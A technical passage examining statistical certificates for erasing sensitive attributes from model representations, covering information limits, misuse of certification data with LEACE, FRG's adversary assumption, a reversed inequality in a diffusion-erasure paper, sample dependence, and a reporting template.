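Jovanović and colleagues ran their tests on tables of personal data, and Gitiaux and Rangwala used similar tables and synthetic data. The figures below for activations (a language model's internal representations) are therefore my calculations, not measurements.

Suppose the engineer replaces one activation per text with one of *k* equally common codes. The table shows the limits on disparity she can expect from 100,000 balanced texts if the codes are unrelated to gender. The FARE limits include only the uncertainty within cells.

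| Codes | Most information per text | Expected limit from FARE | Expected one-sided limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 bits | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| 200 | 7.6 bits | 0.20 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.48 | 0.087 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | above 0.95 | 0.25 |

A thousand codes may be enough to convey a document's topic or risk category, but they are far too few to replace the activations inside a working model. Identifying the current token (a word or part of a word) in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, and a useful activation must also carry information about the context. With 50,000 codes, the engineer would need about 13 million labelled texts to get a one-sided limit near 0.05.

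The choice of codes matters too. Jovanović and colleagues tried forming cells with k-means, which groups nearby points. The certification procedure worked, but the measured disparities and the limits were much worse than with FARE's trees, because k-means does not take the sensitive groups into account. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), in *Fair Representations by Compression*, instead learn binary codes and control how much information the codes carry. This looks like a more natural starting point for activations than a tree, but the code would have to be short, since ten bits already allow 1,024 different outputs.

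Adding noise requires even more texts than using discrete codes. At a ratio of 2, the noise added to a 4,096-dimensional activation is typically about 32 times as long as the longest activation. By the standard formula for a Gaussian channel, the noisy activation can carry at most 2.9 bits about the original, little more than six discrete codes can. Projecting the activation onto a few coordinates first would reduce the length of the noise but wouldn't raise this limit. Each additional bit of capacity quadruples the number of texts needed for the same margin, compared with doubling it for discrete codes. For 15.6 bits and a margin of 0.05, even the tighter version of the bound requires about four trillion texts per group.

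All these figures are for one activation per text, but a language model produces one for every token. If the engineer releases a six-valued code for each of five tokens, there are 7,776 combinations, and a separate certificate for each code doesn't cover a classifier that reads all five. If the engineer adds noise instead, the ratio grows with the square root of the number of activations. A hundred activations, each with a ratio of 2, have a joint ratio of up to 20, and at 20 the exponential factor in the bound is about 10^87.

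## Checking a claimed guarantee

Suppose the engineer's colleague has to decide whether to rely on a certificate from another company. He should first ask how the company used its data, because a mistake there can invalidate the rest of the certificate.

### Did anyone fit the eraser to the certification texts?

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues published LEACE, a linear eraser computed directly from a formula, without training. For a two-valued concept, LEACE estimates the difference between the two groups' average representations and removes a single direction, changing the representations as little as possible. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the two averages are then equal on the texts used to fit LEACE, so a logistic probe trained to the optimum on those texts gives every text the same score.

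Applying the one-sided formula to these texts with balanced labels gives a training loss of ln 2. The measured leakage is therefore zero, so the certificate equals the sampling slack, however much leakage remains in the population.

The formula fails here because the best probe $f^*$ is no longer fixed before the sample is drawn. The loss on each text depends on all the other texts through the eraser, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. An extreme example is an eraser that stores the certification texts, replaces each of them with zeros and leaves all other texts unchanged. Every probe then fails on the sample but works as well as before on new texts.

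LEACE does much less damage because it removes only one direction. We can estimate the damage in whitened coordinates, which rescale the representation so that every direction has variance 1. He and colleagues find that if the original signal was strong, the squared distance between the two groups' averages on new data scales with *d*/*n*, the number of coordinates divided by the number of fitting texts, and does not depend on how strong the signal was.

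For two groups of equal size, the squared distance between their averages is about 4*d*/*n*, because each coordinate of the estimated difference has a sampling variance of 4/*n*. With 768 coordinates and 10,000 texts, the averages remain about 0.55 standard deviations apart. If both groups are Gaussian, a linear probe can be right 61% of the time on new texts. With 100,000 texts, it can be right 53.5% of the time.

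This leak is about *d*/(2*n*) nats, the same amount by which fitting noise lowers the training loss on fresh texts. LEACE has removed the sample's noise along with the signal, so a probe can't fit that noise on the sample. New texts don't share the noise, so the removed direction is slightly wrong for them.

He and colleagues measured the effect on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, using four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. The table gives the AUROC after LEACE, with ranges covering the four encoders. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other.

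| Probe | Evaluated on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The fitting data | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear | New people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Neural network | New people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

They fitted each eraser on roughly 93,000 images. For that many images, the estimate above gives an AUROC of 0.55 when the groups are balanced. The agreement may be partly luck, since the data contain several photographs of each person and the attributes may not be balanced.

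A certificate on reused texts can sometimes be repaired. LEACE followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe on the original embeddings, so a bound that covers all linear probes at once still applies, even though the sample helped to choose the combination. The repaired bound must include the complexity term that the one-sided argument avoided, and the caps on the weights must also hold for the combined probe. For 100,000 texts and a largest loss of 2 nats, the repaired limit is 0.019 nats. The invalid calculation gives 0.0077, and the engineer could expect about 0.012 from fresh texts after perfect erasure. The repair helps little with a neural eraser, because the combined family is far richer.

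A claimed guarantee is easier to check if the report lists which texts were used for which purpose. He and colleagues fitted the eraser on one part of the data, trained the attackers on another and scored them on a third.

### Does the limit cover every probe or one adversary?

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, want to let the user choose both a tolerance ε and a confidence level. Their method, FRG, is meant to ensure that no downstream classifier has a disparity above ε. It has four steps:

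1. Split the data, with 90% for training an encoder and 10% for a final test.
2. On the larger part, train a neural network, the adversary, to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation.
3. Run the adversary on the test part, pair people from the two groups, and compute a confidence interval for the adversary's disparity with Student's *t*-test.
4. Release the encoder if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε. Otherwise report "No Solution Found".

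The interval in step 3 is a held-out score, with a margin of error, for a single trained network. Luo and colleagues extend it to all classifiers by assuming that the adversary is optimal, meaning that no other classifier has a larger disparity. Their main theorem assumes a valid limit on the worst case and proves only that accepting or rejecting the encoder based on that limit preserves the confidence level.

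People usually doubt such an assumption because training may have missed a better network. FRG's design adds a second reason for doubt. The adversary learns from the same data as the encoder, which is trained to keep an adversary's disparity low on exactly those data. In the extreme case of LEACE, a logistic adversary trained on the fitting data gives everyone the same score, so its disparity on any test set is zero, however much the representation leaks. FRG's encoder doesn't cancel the signal exactly, but the error is still toward understating the leakage. He and colleagues avoided the problem by training their attackers on separate data.

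Unequal group sizes can also lead a test to use the wrong adversary. In the Adult dataset, used in the FRG experiments, about a third of the people belong to the smaller gender group. Suppose that group is women and the representation is a single bit that is equally often 0 and 1. Women make up 45% of the people with a 1 and 21% of those with a 0. The most accurate gender classifier therefore always answers "man", so its disparity is zero. Constant answers also give the *t*-test an interval of zero width, so the encoder would pass at any tolerance. But a classifier that answers yes whenever the bit is 1 does so for 68% of women and 41% of men, a disparity of 0.27. The optimal adversary compares the predicted probability of belonging to a group with that group's overall share instead of one half, so a reviewer should ask which cut-off the test used.

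Luo and colleagues tested FRG on three datasets, repeating each experiment 20 times with different training sets and δ = 0.1. They report that FRG kept the measured disparity below ε in at least 90% of trials, including when a network tried to predict the sensitive attribute. It also returned an encoder in at least 90% of trials. Most of the six competing methods exceeded ε more often. FARE didn't, but its certificates were often several times larger than the target ε.

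These trials are weak evidence for the guarantee. Even 20 successes out of 20 would only rule out failure rates above 14%, at 95% confidence. The trials also measure disparity with trained networks, so they would miss any classifier that training fails to find. The comparison with FARE is uneven because FARE's limit covers every classifier and doesn't assume an optimal adversary.

Luo and colleagues defend their design by saying that an approximately optimal adversary was sufficient in practice, and that an adversary trained separately is more reliable than one trained jointly with the encoder. An earlier version of FRG, in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023), used the main alternative to an adversary, an upper bound on the mutual information between the representation and the sensitive attribute. This bound limits the disparity of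 every classifier, but Luo and colleagues found it too loose.

That approach is logically sound but hard to use. For two groups of equal size, a disparity of Δ requires at least Δ²/2 nats of information, so guaranteeing a disparity of at most 0.04 requires showing that the representation carries no more than about 0.0008 nats about the group. The simplest computable upper bound is the average divergence between the encoder's output distribution for each input and a fixed reference distribution. This bound counts information about the whole input, not just the group, so a representation that met the target would be useless for almost anything else.

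The *t*-test is a smaller concern. It assumes that the average is approximately normal, which is usually reasonable for large samples but makes the stated confidence approximate. Luo and colleagues found Hoeffding's inequality too conservative. On Adult, the test part contains only about 820 people from the smaller group. With that many pairs, Hoeffding's slack is 0.086, which is larger than two of the four tolerances they tried.

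FRG therefore provides a reasonable confidence limit for one serious attack. To guarantee the result for all classifiers, one would have to add to ε the gap between that attack and the best possible one, which the procedure does not measure.

### Does each inequality point the right way?

An argument can use fresh data and well-known theorems and still prove the opposite of what the guarantee requires. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) claims provable erasure for diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a picture that matches a text prompt. Its method, SCORE, retrains such a model until a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from a picture whether the prompt contained an unwanted concept.

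Let *C* be 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, with both equally common, and let *X* be the picture. Leakage is the mutual information *I*(*C*;*X*). Fu and colleagues first try to show from a sample that $e^*$, the lowest error rate that a discriminator of any form can achieve, is close to 50%. They then convert $e^*$ into a limit on leakage.

For the first part, they take the trained discriminator's error rate $\hat e$ on *n* sample pictures and state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

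$$|e^*-\hat e|\;\le\;O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(D)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

VC(*D*) is the VC dimension of the family of discriminators. A VC bound limits the gap between sample error and true error only for discriminators in that family, and the best possible discriminator may lie far outside it. Suppose the family has two members, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. Its VC dimension is 1, and both members are wrong half the time. If the model still draws a dog whenever the prompt contains "dog", and never otherwise, then the best possible discriminator's error, $e^*$, is zero. The true gap between the family's error and $e^*$ is 50 percentage points, while the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

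The trained discriminator's true error rate, like that of any failed probe, is only an upper bound on $e^*$, but a limit on leakage requires a lower bound.

The second part converts $e^*$ into information in three steps:

1. By Fano's inequality, the uncertainty about *C* after seeing the picture satisfies $H(C|X)\le h(e^*)$, where *h* is the binary entropy function from the linear certificate. This is correct.
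2. From this, Fu and colleagues conclude that $I(C;X)=H(C)-H(C|X)\le\ln 2-h(e^*)$. But subtracting a quantity that is *at most* $h(e^*)$ leaves *at least* $\ln 2-h(e^*)$. Fano's inequality gives a lower limit on leakage.
3. They then use $h(e^*)\ge\ln(1-2e^*)$ to reach their stated limit, $I(C;X)\le\ln\frac1{1-2e^*}$. The inequality is true but trivial, since its right-hand side is never positive. It would also give a limit larger by ln 2 than the one they state.

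An earlier theorem in the same paper has the inequality in the right direction. It limits the leakage to ln 2 minus the *average* of $h(p)$ over pictures, where *p* is the true probability that *C* = 1 for a given picture. The later proof in effect replaces this average with the entropy of the average error, which is at least as large, so the proof subtracts too much.

The correct upper limit is the Hellman-Raviv inequality. The entropy function is concave and rises from 0 at *p* = 0 to ln 2 at *p* = 1/2. On that interval it therefore lies on or above the straight line between the two points, and by symmetry

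$$h(p)\;\ge\;2\min(p,\,1-p)\ln 2$$

For a given picture, the best discriminator is wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*), and this averages to $e^*$. Averaging both sides gives $H(C|X)\ge 2e^*\ln 2$, so

$$I(C;X)\;\le\;(1-2e^*)\ln 2$$

The table compares the limits, in nats.

| Best possible error | SCORE's upper limit | Correct lower limit (Fano) | Correct upper limit (Hellman-Raviv) |
|---|---|---|---|
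| 0% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10% | 0.223 | 0.368 | 0.555 |
| 25% | 0.693 | 0.131 | 0.347 |
| 40% | 1.609 | 0.020 | 0.139 |
| 49% | 3.912 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |

SCORE's limit is zero when the picture reveals the concept completely, and it grows without bound as the error approaches 50%. Fu and colleagues correctly write that leakage vanishes at 50%, but their formula gives the opposite result. The limit is vacuous at errors of 25% or more.

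The Hellman-Raviv limit can't be improved in general. If half of the pictures determine *C* and the other half carry no information about it, the lowest possible error is 25% and the leakage is 0.347 nats, which equals the limit.

A reviewer can catch such mistakes without following the proof by checking two extreme cases. When a representation hides nothing, the leakage limit must be at least the concept's full entropy. A useful limit must also become small as the best possible error approaches 50%.

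The correct inequality is useful when someone has proved a lower limit on the best possible error. For example, the one-sided certificate for the six-cell encoder limited every classifier's balanced accuracy to 53.9%. With equally large groups, the error is therefore at least 46.1%, so the cell number carries at most 0.054 nats of information about gender.

### Does the family cover the actual recipients?

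A correct theorem may concern the wrong probes. The experiment by Xu and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which features hidden from one family leaked to others, is a good test case because their appendix defines the families exactly. The main text describes all of them as neural networks, but one isn't:

- Family A predicts the sensitive attribute from a weighted average of the training labels, where each training point's weight depends on its distance from the new point. Its only adjustable number sets how quickly the weights change with distance.
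- Family B contains neural networks with two layers.
- Family C contains neural networks with three layers and a slightly different activation function.

The sensitive attributes were gender in Adult, age in a German credit dataset, and 18 combinations of age and gender in Health. In one case, Xu and colleagues trained features to hide the attribute from family A and then attacked them with family B. The features looked evenly mixed in a two-dimensional plot, but the attacking network reached an AUROC of 0.857.

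Family A has only one adjustable number, so certifying it would take very few examples if its training points came from a separate sample. A valid certificate might show almost no leakage to family A even though a small neural network could read the attribute from the same features. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of a tight limit from a modest sample until the definition of V explains why it is tight.

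A guarantee for probes with one kernel may also not hold for probes with another. Suppose a representation consists of three independent coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. No single coordinate or product of two coordinates is correlated with the label. A quadratic kernel uses only these features, so the MMD between the two label groups is zero and every quadratic kernel probe gives both groups the same average score. A cubic kernel also includes the product of all three coordinates, so a cubic kernel probe can recover the label exactly.

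A recipient may also know something that the certified probes didn't get as input. To study this, He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. In their scenario, the hospital releases image embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. Chest tubes and pneumothorax are strongly associated, as 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also show pneumothorax.

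After LEACE, the embeddings still revealed information about the tube that the diagnosis doesn't. When an attacker had both, the AUROC for detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis was 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), and the diagnosis can't help tell those patients apart. A reviewer could miss this by comparing the AUROC from the embeddings alone, 0.804, with the AUROC from the diagnosis alone, 0.886.

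Stronger linear erasure doesn't solve this. When the diagnosis and the tube are associated, a proof by He and colleagues shows that if a representation has equal averages for the tube groups both overall and within each diagnosis, its averages for the two diagnoses must also be equal. Linear probes would then be useless for detecting pneumothorax. The hospital therefore has to choose whether to prevent leakage overall or within each diagnosis.

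If recipients know the diagnosis, the certificate should cover probes that receive it as an extra input, and leakage should mean how much they improve on probes that receive only the diagnosis. The one-sided argument also gives a lower bound on the loss of the probes with the extra input.

### Does the sample support the confidence level?

Certificates for language models often use the number of tokens as the sample size. Suppose a certificate for activations uses 100,000 tokens from 200 documents, each by a different author. If the loss is at most 2 nats, the formula for 100,000 independent draws gives a slack of 0.0077 nats. But the tokens aren't independent, because all 500 tokens in a document have the same author and their activations reflect the same topic and style.

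Treating each document as one sample fixes this. The average loss within each document also lies between 0 and 2 nats, and the averages for different documents are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with *n* = 200. The slack becomes 0.173 nats, more than 20 times the earlier value. If documents differ in length, the bound applies to an average over documents instead of tokens.

Images raise the same issue. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, so He and colleagues kept all photographs of one person on the same side of every split. When they resampled to estimate uncertainty, they did so by person, or by patient in the X-ray study.

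Multiple certificates are less of a problem if δ is divided among them in advance. The union bound justifies this even if all the certificates use the same sample. Xu and colleagues use it when they estimate V-information between every ordered pair of *m* variables, which multiplies the failure probability by *m*(*m* − 1). For 32 layers and 50 concepts, an engineer needs 1,600 certificates. Dividing δ = 0.05 among them raises the slack for 100,000 independent texts from 0.0077 to only 0.0144 nats.

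Unreported attempts are more dangerous. If a company tries 40 erasers on one certification sample and publishes the best result with δ = 0.05, the stated confidence is wrong. A union bound can cover all 40 if the company fixed the list in advance and fitted every eraser on other data. An eraser designed after seeing the results for an earlier one depends on the sample, so it needs fresh texts. Luo and colleagues' FRG avoids this problem by stopping after a failed test instead of trying another encoder.

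For example, He and colleagues tested on CelebA whether a modified LEACE, which erases within groups that share a task label, reduced task performance less than the original did. The *p*-values for the four encoders were between 0.014 and 0.039, which would normally count as significant. Correcting for the twelve tests they had planned raised the values to between 0.056 and 0.109, and they reported the hypothesis as unsupported.

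Finally, the certificate covers only the distribution that produced the sample. Suppose 5% of the texts that recipients eventually see come from a new source, and the labels remain balanced. In the worst case, these texts reveal gender completely. The engineer's limit then rises from 0.0104 nats to

$$0.95\times0.0104+0.05\times\ln 2\;\approx\;0.045\ \text{nats}$$

Calculating even this figure requires knowing the share of new texts. Luo and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't depend on the downstream labels, so recipients can change the prediction task. They leave changes in the inputs or the sensitive attributes to future work.

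The shift can be deliberate. Fu and colleagues argue that if pictures are independent of the concept for one set of prompts, adversarial prompts can't bring the concept back. Their proof assumes that adversarial prompts produce pictures from the same distribution as the original prompts. But a model that no longer draws a dog for prompts containing "dog" may still draw one for "a barking pet on a lead". Independence on the original prompts doesn't rule this out, and people who want to recover the concept will look for such prompts.

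### A template for reporting a certificate

The right-hand column shows what the engineer would report for her linear certificate. Others can keep the left-hand column and replace the entries.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 95% confidence over the draw of the sample, no probe in V extracts more than 0.0104 nats about the author's gender |
| Representation | Model and layer, version of the eraser, and the length *X* to which she shortens embeddings |
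| Earlier use of data | Separate texts for fitting the eraser and choosing *X* and V, with no authors in common with the certification sample |
| Family V | Logistic probes that receive only the embedding, with *XW* + β ≤ 1.85 and the values of *X*, *W* and β |
| Sample | 100,000 texts, one per author, half by women, with their source and dates |
| Training optimum | Loss of 0.6908 where the solver stopped, proven lower limit of 0.6905, and a file with the numbers $\alpha_i$ for checking it |
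| Bound | One-sided limit from Hoeffding's inequality, largest loss 2 nats, slack 0.0077 nats |
| Number of attempts | One eraser, one family and one certificate on this sample, so δ = 0.05 is undivided |
| Attacks from outside V | Held-out AUROC of the best neural, kernel and nearest-neighbour probes, as lower limits on what other recipients could recover |
| Exclusions | Accuracy of hard thresholds, recipients who know other facts about the author, and texts from other sources |
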